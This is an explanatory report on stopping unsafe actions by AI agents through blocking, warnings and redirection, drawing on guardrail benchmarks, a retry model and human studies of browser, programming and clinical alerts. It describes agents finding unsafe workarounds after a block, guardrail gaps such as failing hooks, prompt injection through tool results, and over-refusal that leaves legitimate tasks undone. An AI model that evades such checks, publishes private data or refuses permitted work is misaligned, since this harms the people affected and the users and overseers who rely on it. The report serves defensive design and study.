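# Blocking, Warning or Redirecting: How to Stop Unsafe Actions by AI Agents

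## What it means to block, warn or redirect an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. It can delete a folder, send a message to the wrong person or put a confidential file on a public website before anyone has checked what it is doing. Developers therefore place safeguards between the model and its tools. When an agent is about to do something unsafe, a safeguard can block the action, warn someone about it, or redirect the agent to a safer way of reaching the same legitimate goal.

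One example illustrates all of these interventions. A user asks an agent to publish a summary report. The rules allow totals and averages but no personal details, and the agent is about to publish a draft that still contains private names. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind to compare ways of checking an agent. The request is legitimate, nobody is attacking the system, and the agent can finish the job safely by removing the names before it publishes.

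### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a proposed action such as running a command. If it returns a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a final message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

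The model only produces text, and the surrounding software carries out the actions. A guardrail is a separate rule or model that checks a proposed tool call before it runs. With a guardrail, the loop has five steps: request, proposed tool call, check, execution and result. In the example, the agent reads some spreadsheets, writes a draft and proposes a call to the publishing tool with the draft attached. The guardrail can check that draft while it is still private.

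OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes checks on the user's request, on tool calls and on the final output, along with pauses for human approval. In the report task, a check on the request would find nothing wrong because the request is harmless, and a check on the agent's closing message would run only after publication. The guide also points out a gap in systems with several agents: request checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. It recommends putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

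A check can also run after a tool has finished. OpenAI's guardrails library looks for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) both before and after each tool call, because a web page or an email can carry such instructions into the next prompt. For this report's purposes, a check after the call comes too late because the tool has already run.

Some safeguards fail without returning a decision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can attach their own checking scripts, called hooks, to points in the agent's loop. By default, a hook that crashes or times out before a tool call does not stop the call, but developers can choose a setting that makes such failures block it. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's guide recommends blocking the action if the reviewer is unavailable.

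### Who hears, who decides, and what else is on offer

Names for interventions vary between systems. *AgentSpec* (2025), which introduces a language for writing agent safety rules, has four: action termination, user inspection, corrective invocation and self-reflection. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) mentions rules that block, log or redirect. Most of these terms can be sorted by who receives the message, who can veto the action and whether the safeguard offers an alternative.

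A warning can go to the user or the agent. A Claude Code hook gives its reason to the agent when it denies a tool call and to the user when it asks for confirmation. Separate fields carry a warning to the user and a note to the agent. The note arrives with the tool's result, so if the publishing call goes ahead, the agent reads about the private names only after the report is out. A designer who wants the agent to consider a risk beforehand has to hold the call back or provide the information earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested the second option by letting the agent consult a predictive model about a planned action and then choose freely what to do.

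A warning, as used here, leaves its recipient free to go ahead. An approval prompt lets the user allow or reject the agent's next action. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run pauses and the software records the pending call. The same run resumes once someone approves or rejects the call, which may be much later.

A guardrail that can block actions on its own can do so in two ways. It can abort the whole task, or it can deny a single action and let the agent continue. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library rejects the offending call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem, but a single setting makes it halt immediately instead.

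Denials differ in how much help they give the agent. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) blocks the call and returns feedback that prompts the agent to reconsider, without revealing the guard's reasoning. The system in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives feedback that names the fault, such as a missing user identifier. A message can go further and propose a specific, safer action that would still complete the task, such as removing the names before release. The safeguard can also make the change itself. For example, a Claude Code hook can replace a tool's arguments before the tool runs, so the publishing tool would receive a redacted draft instead of the original. Redirection covers both the suggestion and the replacement.

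| Intervention | Who receives the message | Who can veto | Alternative offered | What happens to the report |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Warning to the user | User | User, by interrupting in time | No | The draft goes out unless the user steps in |
| Warning to the agent | Agent | Agent | Sometimes | The agent edits the draft or publishes it anyway |
| Approval prompt | User | User | Usually not | The draft waits for a yes or a no |
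| Abort | User | Guardrail | No | Nothing goes out and the task ends |
| Bare denial | Agent | Guardrail | No | The draft stays private and the agent chooses its next step |
| Denial with guidance | Agent | Guardrail | Yes, as advice | The agent removes the names and submits a new draft for checking |
| Substitution | Agent or user, if anyone | Guardrail | Yes, and the safeguard carries it out | A redacted version goes out |

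Real systems combine these rows. Naik and colleagues let the agent revise a rejected call up to a set number of times. After that, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives feedback and chooses whether to decline the task or revise the action, and the guardrail checks any revision. This second check matters for the report because an agent told to redact may miss a name.

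Refusal, where the model itself declines a request, needs no guardrail because developers train it into the model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal suits chatbots better than agents. Withholding a dangerous piece of text removes the danger, but refusing to act leaves the user's task undone, and the safe course is usually to do the task within limits. The report fits this argument because the user needs it published, and deleting the names would protect the people in it at least as well as refusing to publish.

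### Measuring safety and finished work

Three measures recur in research on agents. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Over-refusal means declining or blocking something harmless, and its rate depends on what a researcher counts as harmless. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, counts a refusal as justified if a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard warranted it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) counts an agent as over-refusing if it stops when a safe path could have advanced the legitimate task. It separately records how often the agent offers a feasible alternative, such as asking for confirmation or preparing a plan without executing it.

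The attack success rate does not apply to the report example, because it has no attacker. It would if one of the spreadsheets contained a planted instruction to publish the names. For accidents, researchers have to count unsafe actions or unsafe outcomes directly.

A safety score on its own is easy to maximise, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. Zhao and colleagues ran an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B through office-style tasks and scored it from 0 to 100 on keeping within its permissions and, separately, on completing the work. With a normal guardrail, it scored 85.1 on safety and 82.4 on completion. They then inverted the guardrail's judgments, so that it treated risky actions as safe and safe actions as risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, while completion fell to 13.7, probably because the guardrail blocked so many harmless steps that the agent had few chances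 to break a rule.

Task success rates mislead in the other direction, because they count unsafe completions as successes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took ordinary desktop tasks that its agent could already complete and altered the surroundings so that a careless shortcut would do damage, always leaving a safe route open. Without a guardrail, the agent reached the stated goal in all 45 tasks but broke a safety condition in 17 of them (37.8%). With a guardrail that sent back feedback and allowed two retries, unsafe completions fell to 15 (33.3%). Safe completions stayed at 28 (62.2%), and the other two runs ended when the agent ran out of retries. One of those two had been a safe success without the guardrail. With only 45 tasks, a change of two runs is weak evidence about the guardrail, but the three-way count shows how each run ended, which neither a safety score nor a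 task success rate would show.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) builds its test cases in pairs to separate good judgment from blanket caution. Both cases share a setting and a goal, but only one contains an action that fulfils the request and avoids the risk. For the report, a pair could be a request for a summary and a request to publish the list of names itself. An agent that refuses both or complies with both is right only once. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) handles requests that mix safe and unsafe parts by grading safety first, then independently grading whether the agent delivered every legitimate part. Only the redacted report passes both checks, because publishing the names is unsafe, even if it could pass on usefulness, and refusing outright leaves the legitimate work undone.

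Researchers disagree about whether making an agent safer means it must finish less work. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that the apparent trade-off is an artifact of scoring. If a refusal counts as both safe behaviour and an unfinished task, an agent that refuses more will always look safer and less capable. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* gives some support to this view, finding that among 12 models, those with lower attack success did not systematically make less progress on the task. But that comparison is between different models, and adding a guardrail to a single model can still reduce how much it completes. Zhao and colleagues scored safety and completion separately and found that a binding check raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score from 64.4 to 74.5 but lowered its completion score from 85.7 to 77.3. False alarms by the guardrail are one plausible cause of such losses. In *StepGuard*'s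 error analysis, about a fifth of the false alarms came from mistaking clumsy work, such as inefficient planning, for a safety violation.

### An illustrative model of retries

A simple model shows how the choice of intervention interacts with what the agent does next. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose the agent has just proposed an unsafe action, such as publishing the draft with the names in it, and the guardrail recognises a share r of unsafe proposals. The remaining 1 − r run whichever intervention the guardrail uses.

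If the guardrail only warns, and the recipient heeds the warning with probability h, the share of unsafe proposals that run is

(1 − r) + r(1 − h).

With r = 0.9 and h = 0.5, this comes to 0.10 + 0.45, or 55%. An abort leaves only the proposals that the guardrail missed, 1 − r, or 10%.

A denial is harder to work out because the agent gets another turn. Let q be the probability that, after a denial, it tries another unsafe route. If that route leads to the blocked result, it is a workaround. Write P for the chance that some unsafe action eventually runs. Either the guardrail misses the first proposal, or it catches the proposal and the agent tries another unsafe route, which puts everything back where it started:

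P = (1 − r) + rqP, and therefore P = (1 − r) / (1 − rq).

With q = 0.5, the figure for a bare denial is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. If redirection cuts q to 0.1 by giving the agent a good alternative, the figure is 0.10 / 0.91, or about 11%, almost as low as for an abort.

The two differ much more in how often the agent finishes its task. Suppose, again only for illustration, that after a bare denial the agent turns to a safe route 20% of the time and stops trying 30% of the time, and that after redirection the figures are 80% and 10%. Suppose also that the guardrail never blocks a safe route. These assumptions give the following outcomes.

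| Intervention | Unsafe action runs | Task finished safely | Neither |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Abort | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Bare denial (q = 0.5) | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| Redirection (q = 0.1) | 11% | 79% | 10% |

The formula for denials assumes unlimited retries and a constant detection rate. Limiting retries helps most against a persistent agent. If the agent always tries another unsafe route after a denial (q = 1), the chance that one eventually gets through is 100% with unlimited retries. Allowing only three proposals in total, as Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did, lowers that chance to 27%. For q = 0.5, the same limit only lowers it from 18% to about 17%.

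A constant detection rate is the more doubtful assumption. After a block, an agent may switch to a kind of action that the guardrail detects less reliably. If r is 0.9 for the first proposal and 0.6 for every later one, a bare denial with q = 0.5 still leaves a 36% chance that an unsafe action gets through. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models find other unsafe paths after a guardrail blocks a direct violation. In practice, then, q is not zero, though its size will depend on the agent and the task.

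A value of 0.9 for r is also generous. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested guardrails on single actions, the most accurate one, built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly labelled roughly 69% of the unsafe actions, as calculated from its published precision and F1 score. The guardrail also blocked actions that it judged unrelated to the task, so it may have stopped a higher share, and newer models may do better. If r is 0.69, the remaining risk is 31% after an abort, 33% after redirection and 47% after a bare denial. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.69 roughly triples the risk under an abort or redirection, while choosing redirection over an abort adds about two percentage points.

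## How people respond to computer security warnings

A warning leaves the decision with its recipient, so its value depends on how often recipients heed it. This rate is h in the model of retries, where the value 0.5 was chosen only for convenience. Web browsers have shown security warnings to many millions of people, and researchers have measured how often people heed them. The rates range from 0% in one laboratory test to 100% in another.

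Most of this research concerns two kinds of browser warning. The first appears when a site is on a list of suspected phishing pages (imitations of trusted sites that collect passwords) or sources of malware. The second appears when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. On a secure connection, which uses a protocol called SSL or TLS, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. A faulty certificate may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just let the certificate expire or set it up badly. Felt's slide deck *Improving SSL warnings* lists other harmless causes, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login page of a Wi-Fi network.

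### The steps between seeing a warning and acting on it

Researchers often analyse warnings with the Communication–Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model. In this model, a person must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it and finally do what it recommends (summarised in Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020, *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*). The remedy depends on which step fails, since clearer wording doesn't help someone who never saw the message.

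Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, used the model to compare active and passive warnings. An active warning interrupts the task and makes the person choose a response, while a passive one changes a colour or displays text without interrupting the task. The researchers told 60 people they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them a fake message from the retailer with a link to an imitation login page.

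| Warning on the imitation page | Participants | Followed a fake link | Entered their details |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning made no measurable difference. It was a small box that took up to five seconds to appear, and typing dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once because they were already typing. Participants noticed Internet Explorer's active warning, but only 10 of the 19 who saw it understood what it meant, compared with 17 of 20 for Firefox's. Internet Explorer's warning also looked like the browser's page for certificate errors, and several participants said they had learned to ignore such pages. Almost everyone who ignored a warning said they had not trusted it.

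The groups were small, and participants used the browser they already had, so the gap between Firefox and Internet Explorer may partly reflect differences between the people who choose each browser. These limitations are less likely to explain the contrast between no effect and a large effect.

Some people did the right thing without going through the earlier steps. Internet Explorer's warning protected two participants who never read it. They thought the site was broken, so they kept closing the warning and clicking the link again, four or five times. About a third of those who left the imitation sites still believed that the emails were genuine and that their orders would be cancelled. A high compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of how many people understood the danger.

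### From the laboratory to the field

Early studies of certificate warnings were discouraging. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people and then watched 100 others look up information in a laboratory. Fewer than half of those surveyed said they would continue past a certificate warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that in the laboratory, 90% of participants continued to their bank's site past the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% continued past the more elaborate warning in Firefox 3. For a university library's site, the figures were 95% in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3.

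Laboratory settings probably inflate such numbers. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting what people did on their own computers. They used statistics that Chrome and Firefox collect from users who agree to share them, and recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. For each type of warning, they calculated the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings that users bypass.

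| Type of warning | Firefox clickthrough | Chrome clickthrough |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In the model of retries with r = 0.9, 16% of unsafe proposals would still run using Firefox's figure for malware warnings, and 73% would using Chrome's figure for certificate warnings. A warning can therefore be fairly close to an abort in effectiveness or have very little effect.

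The two browsers' clickthrough rates for certificate warnings differ partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times, the rate is 50% in Firefox (one clickthrough out of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine out of ten). Chrome also blocked some sites outright, including PayPal and Twitter, which removed cases where people might have been especially careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure also rests on fewer than 11,000 warnings, shown to users of pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

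At least some users seem to have paid attention to the warnings. Chrome's certificate warning named the specific fault, and users bypassed 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Users who turned back also took longer to decide. Of those who turned back, 47% did so within 3.5 seconds, while 47% of those who continued clicked through within 1.5 seconds. Users rarely sought further explanation, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings.

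### Opinionated design

Google then tried to lower Chrome's clickthrough rate for certificate warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a redesign meant to improve both comprehension and adherence, the share of warnings after which people do not proceed. The new warning replaced technical language about certificates with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. It also used what the paper calls opinionated design, visual cues that promote a recommended choice. A bright blue button led back to safety. To continue, the user had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

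The researchers tested the words and the layout separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with 4,000 to 4,700 warnings in each condition.

| Text | Layout | Adherence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

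The new warning text barely improved comprehension. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 responses to one-question surveys that showed the text of a warning. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the warning while checking email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text but no better than guessing. Another question asked which information would be at risk on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements with either text, and most people chose "All of the above".

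A design that works this way is still a warning by the definition used for agents, because the user keeps the veto. But the information in it seems to contribute little to its effect. Kaiser and colleagues faced the same difficulty with warnings about disinformation. In a study with 238 online workers, full-page warnings changed which sources people used, but neither comprehension nor fear of harm explained the effect. They suggest that people may have been responding to the friction of an interrupted task.

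The effect of friction by itself is less settled. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, which took two clicks to bypass, had higher clickthrough rates than Firefox's, which took one. *How to Design Browser Security and Privacy Alerts* (Shepherd and Renaud, 2018), a review of 72 papers, turned this finding into a guideline that effort does not deter people from bypassing warnings. Felt and colleagues interpreted the evidence differently and estimated the gain from extra steps at 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated each step is. These positions are compatible if an extra click has little effect on someone who has already decided to proceed, while hiding the option to proceed helps an undecided person see what the browser recommends.

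The warning effectively blocks users who never find the hidden link. Felt and colleagues worried that these users might switch browsers, as some of Sunshine's participants had asked to do. They watched Chrome's help forum and saw no complaints about a missing link, but users who had switched browsers would have had no reason to complain.

Opinionated design also falls short of redirection, because the blue button takes the user away from the danger but leaves the original task unfinished. Kaiser and colleagues' first experiment, with 40 participants, was closer to redirection. Each person had to find a fact and knew of two websites that contained it, only one of which carried a warning. A full-page warning was much more effective than a label in the search results at getting people to use the other site, partly because many people overlooked or misunderstood the label. People who heeded the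 warning lost little, since they could still complete the task.

### Habituation

People pay less attention to a message the more often they see it. In an early sign of this habituation, Egelman and colleagues found that participants who recognised a warning were less likely to read all of it. Anderson and colleagues later studied habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) reports that, in their study, activity in visual areas had already dropped at the second showing of a warning and kept falling with each repetition. The drop was larger for security warnings than for ordinary software images.

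Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, combined fMRI with eye tracking over five days because a single scanner session cannot show how habituation develops in daily life. They found that the pattern of habituation held across the working week. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown, held attention better than conventional warnings throughout the experiment.

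*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment to test whether people heeded warnings about app permissions. Adherence fell substantially over the three weeks, but it fell more slowly among people who received polymorphic warnings, which vary in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), published by the researchers' university, puts the benefit at 20%, but does not make clear whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.

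Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In two field experiments and an fMRI experiment, *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who grow used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or having people respond to them in a different way, reduced the effect. Internet Explorer's phishing warning had the same weakness in 2007 because it looked like a more common, less serious message.

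Other warnings are designed to force users to pay attention. Korka and colleagues' review covers warnings that jiggle, dialogs that vary how users must respond, prompts that users must swipe, and visual devices that draw the eye to the information needed for the decision. Several of these improved attention or choices in experiments. Attention also recovers after a period without the message, so showing fewer warnings helps too.

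How often people saw each message may explain why adherence to Chrome's redesigned certificate warning held steady for months while adherence in the permission experiment fell within weeks. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for a single request could ask its user for approval far more often.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

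Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error fastest and most often. Habituation would produce that pattern, but so would a sensible judgement that the error is usually harmless. Herley (2009) argues for the second explanation in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, saying that people who reject security advice often judge the burden of following it more accurately than the experts who give it.

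Herley compares the time users spend following security advice with the time it saves them. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case. Herley applies the same reasoning to phishing. He puts annual losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. That is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage, and banks usually refund the losses. He also found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all such errors were false alarms.

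The effect of a given false alarm rate depends on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are. Suppose that 10 in every million connections are under attack, and that a browser warns about all 10 but also about 0.1% of harmless connections. It then displays about 1,010 warnings, and about 99% of them are false alarms, even though the browser is right about 99.9% of harmless connections.

Even so, ignoring these warnings may be a mistake. Let p be the share of warnings that are real, H the harm that heeding a real one prevents, and c the cost of heeding any warning. Heeding pays on average if

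pH > c.

If an attack loses the user ten hours and turning back takes two minutes, the user should heed the warning as long as more than 1 warning in 300 is real. If 1 in 101 is real, the user should turn back. If only one connection in a million is under attack, about 1 warning in 1,000 is real, and the user should carry on, even though the warning and the detector are the same.

In Akhawe and Felt's field data, users heeded between 77% and 93% of malware and phishing warnings, which came from a list with a negligible rate of false alarms. In each browser, they heeded certificate warnings, which had many false alarms, much less often. These results contradict the idea that people ignore all warnings, but they fit Herley's account of why people ignore some. His claim that certificate warnings had never helped anyone is now harder to defend. Felt and colleagues point to later attacks on Facebook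 users in Syria and on Google and GitHub users in China that set off such warnings.

The effect of redesigning Chrome's warning is harder to explain by rational choice alone. The redesign nearly doubled adherence in the experiment without making the warnings any more accurate. People also don't calculate reliably when they are given the figures. Korka and colleagues report that in an experiment by Redmiles and colleagues that spelled out costs and benefits, rationality accounted for only 48% to 56% of security decisions.

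Higher adherence also doesn't necessarily make people safer. Felt and colleagues could not tell which of their warnings reflected real attacks, so the additional people who turned back may mostly have been giving up on harmless sites. Giving up on a harmless site is the human counterpart of over-refusal, and a field study can't detect it by counting only clicks. Fewer false alarms would raise p and give people more reason to heed the same warning.

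Herley's calculation concerns harm to the person who sees the warning. When an agent is about to publish private names, a user who dismisses the warning saves a minute, but the people named in the draft are harmed. Dismissing the warning can then be rational for the user and still do more harm than good overall.

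## What people do when software stops them or offers a safer option

Chrome's blue button took people away from a dangerous site but did not give them what they had gone there to get. Some tools for programmers and doctors flag an unsafe choice and suggest a safer one that does the same job. Others refuse to carry out the unsafe choice. Hospitals have tested both kinds of software in randomised trials, and one trial also recorded how a block harmed the patients it was meant to protect.

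### Safer code for programmers

Programmers can easily write insecure encryption code without noticing, because it runs just as well as secure code. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python, to print a warning when a program used certain insecure methods. The warning identified the line at fault, described the possible consequences and gave a secure replacement. Programmers could ignore the warning or follow its instructions for turning it off.

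Fifty-three developers attempted two short tasks online, some with the modified library and some with the original. The warning appeared 11 times, and in 8 of those cases (73%) the developer then submitted secure code. Developers using the original library wrote 22 comparable pieces of insecure code and made only one of them secure. The warning had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

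Only three of the eight secure solutions used the sample code as given. In the other five, the developer chose a different secure mode of encryption. Two of these developers seem to have had trouble getting the sample to run. The sample may therefore have helped mainly by showing developers what kind of solution to look for.

These numbers are small, and they come from volunteers who answered one of 38,533 emailed invitations or a post on a forum. Five other people saw a warning and quit before finishing. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 73% to 50%. The experiment had no group that saw the warning without the sample code, so we can't tell how much the sample code added.

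Incomplete detection further limited the benefit. Among developers who had the modified library, the warning appeared in only 11 of the 22 insecure cases, which corresponds to r = 0.5 in the model of retries. With h = 0.73, about 64% of the insecure code would remain, most of it code that the library never flagged.

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, intervened earlier, while programmers were still looking for code to copy from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They trained a neural network to recognise insecure encryption code and found that 99.37% of the site's insecure examples had a secure counterpart that served the same purpose. They then built a version of the site that warned about insecure examples, recommended secure ones and linked to them from each warning. It also showed a reminder if someone copied insecure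 code anyway.

In a laboratory test of 27 people, mostly students, 16 used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one. The modified site significantly improved security overall, but its effect varied by task.

| Task | Secure solutions, modified site | Secure solutions, ordinary site |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Generate an encryption key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Accept only one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |
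| Choose an encryption method | 86.7% | 81.8% |

On two other tasks, fewer than half of the solutions from the modified site were secure, and the improvement over the ordinary site was not statistically significant.

The links to safer examples had the least effect of all the changes. Participants clicked them 22 times and pasted code from the linked posts four times, although most remembered seeing them. The reminder, which appeared just after a person picked a particular piece of code, seems to have mattered more. Despite the warnings, people on the modified site copied insecure and secure code in the same proportion as people on the ordinary site. But they then tended to discard the insecure code and look for something else, whereas the other group pasted it into their programs. Fischer and colleagues credit the reminder for this difference.

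Redirection also caused some errors. One of the tasks with weaker results was to create an initialisation vector, a value that an encryption method needs before it can start. Four people submitted insecure solutions that reused code the neural network had wrongly recommended. Checking every suggestion would have prevented this. Others combined pieces of several examples, each correctly marked as secure, into something insecure, and only a check of the finished program would have caught that error.

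### A near hard stop on a dangerous drug pair

Hospital doctors order drugs through software that checks each order and can display an alert. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) attribute the modest results of drug-interaction alerts to clinicians' low response to them. To address this, a hard stop blocks the order until the clinician takes a further step, usually calling the pharmacy.

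Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near hard stop on prescribing two drugs together. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals either to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to point out the risk (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

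When a clinician in the alert group tried to order one drug for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. The combination was described as "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could get past the block by phoning the pharmacist or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In this report's terms, the alert was a denial with a procedure for exceptions. It included instructions for proceeding but did not suggest another antibiotic.

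Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the control group. The block cut reordering by about half, from 86.5% to 43%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians in the alert group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is based on adjusted odds, which make the change look larger when the outcome is this common. The ten-minute limit may also have put the control group at a disadvantage, since a pharmacist's call after that point could not affect the result.

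Clinicians' compliance was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, even when the software blocked the order. The groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also looked each month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alerts concerned 52 patients, so treatment was disrupted for about 1 in 13. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, but the hospital's ethics board judged the risk serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert.

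The trial counted orders, not the bleeds the alert prevented, so it could not determine whether the alert did more good than harm. It does show that blocking can harm patients even when exceptions are available, because two ways past the block did not ensure that every patient who needed a drug received it. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts, so there is little sign that they abused it. Penn Medicine's hospitals later used a system in which a pharmacist called to discuss whether to change the prescription when a clinician ordered both drugs.

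### Suggesting another treatment

Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested gentler methods on a more common problem, antibiotics prescribed for illnesses that don't call for them, such as influenza and acute bronchitis. Their trial, published in *JAMA*, covered 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received education about prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months.

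- **Suggested alternatives:** the ordering software offered a set of treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification:** the software asked clinicians to type a reason for prescribing an antibiotic, which went into the patient's record.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

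The table shows the share of visits that ended in an unnecessary prescription. The last column compares each intervention's change with the control group's, adjusted for overlapping interventions and earlier trends.

| Intervention | At the start | After 18 months | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
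| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Justification and peer comparison clearly beat the control group. Suggested alternatives did not (p = 0.66 for the difference in trend), though their estimated benefit was almost the same as that of peer comparison. The trial therefore leaves open whether the suggestions helped. The control group's rate fell by 11 points, which left less room for any intervention to show a benefit.

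The successful methods relied on people caring what others thought of their decisions. A typed reason stays in the record where colleagues can read it, and a ranking shows a doctor how others behave. The researchers followed the clinicians for another 12 months after the interventions ended, covering 7,489 visits, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from an infectious-disease research centre. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that the effect of peer comparison lasted. The researchers suggested that it lasted because it had never depended on prompts in the records software, and because doctors may have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity.

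The later INSPIRE trials got clearer results from an intervention that included suggested substitutes. Hospital doctors often start with an extended-spectrum antibiotic, which covers resistant bacteria, when a standard one would be enough. The INSPIRE software estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection from more than 60 variables. If a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug and the estimated risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended standard antibiotics. Doctors could override it for any reason.

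*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports that an intervention using computerized prompts, tested in 59 hospitals, reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first days of treatment by 28.4% compared with routine efforts to improve prescribing. Hospital stays averaged about seven days in both groups. Across the trials for four kinds of infection, the reductions ranged from 17% to 35%, according to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*.

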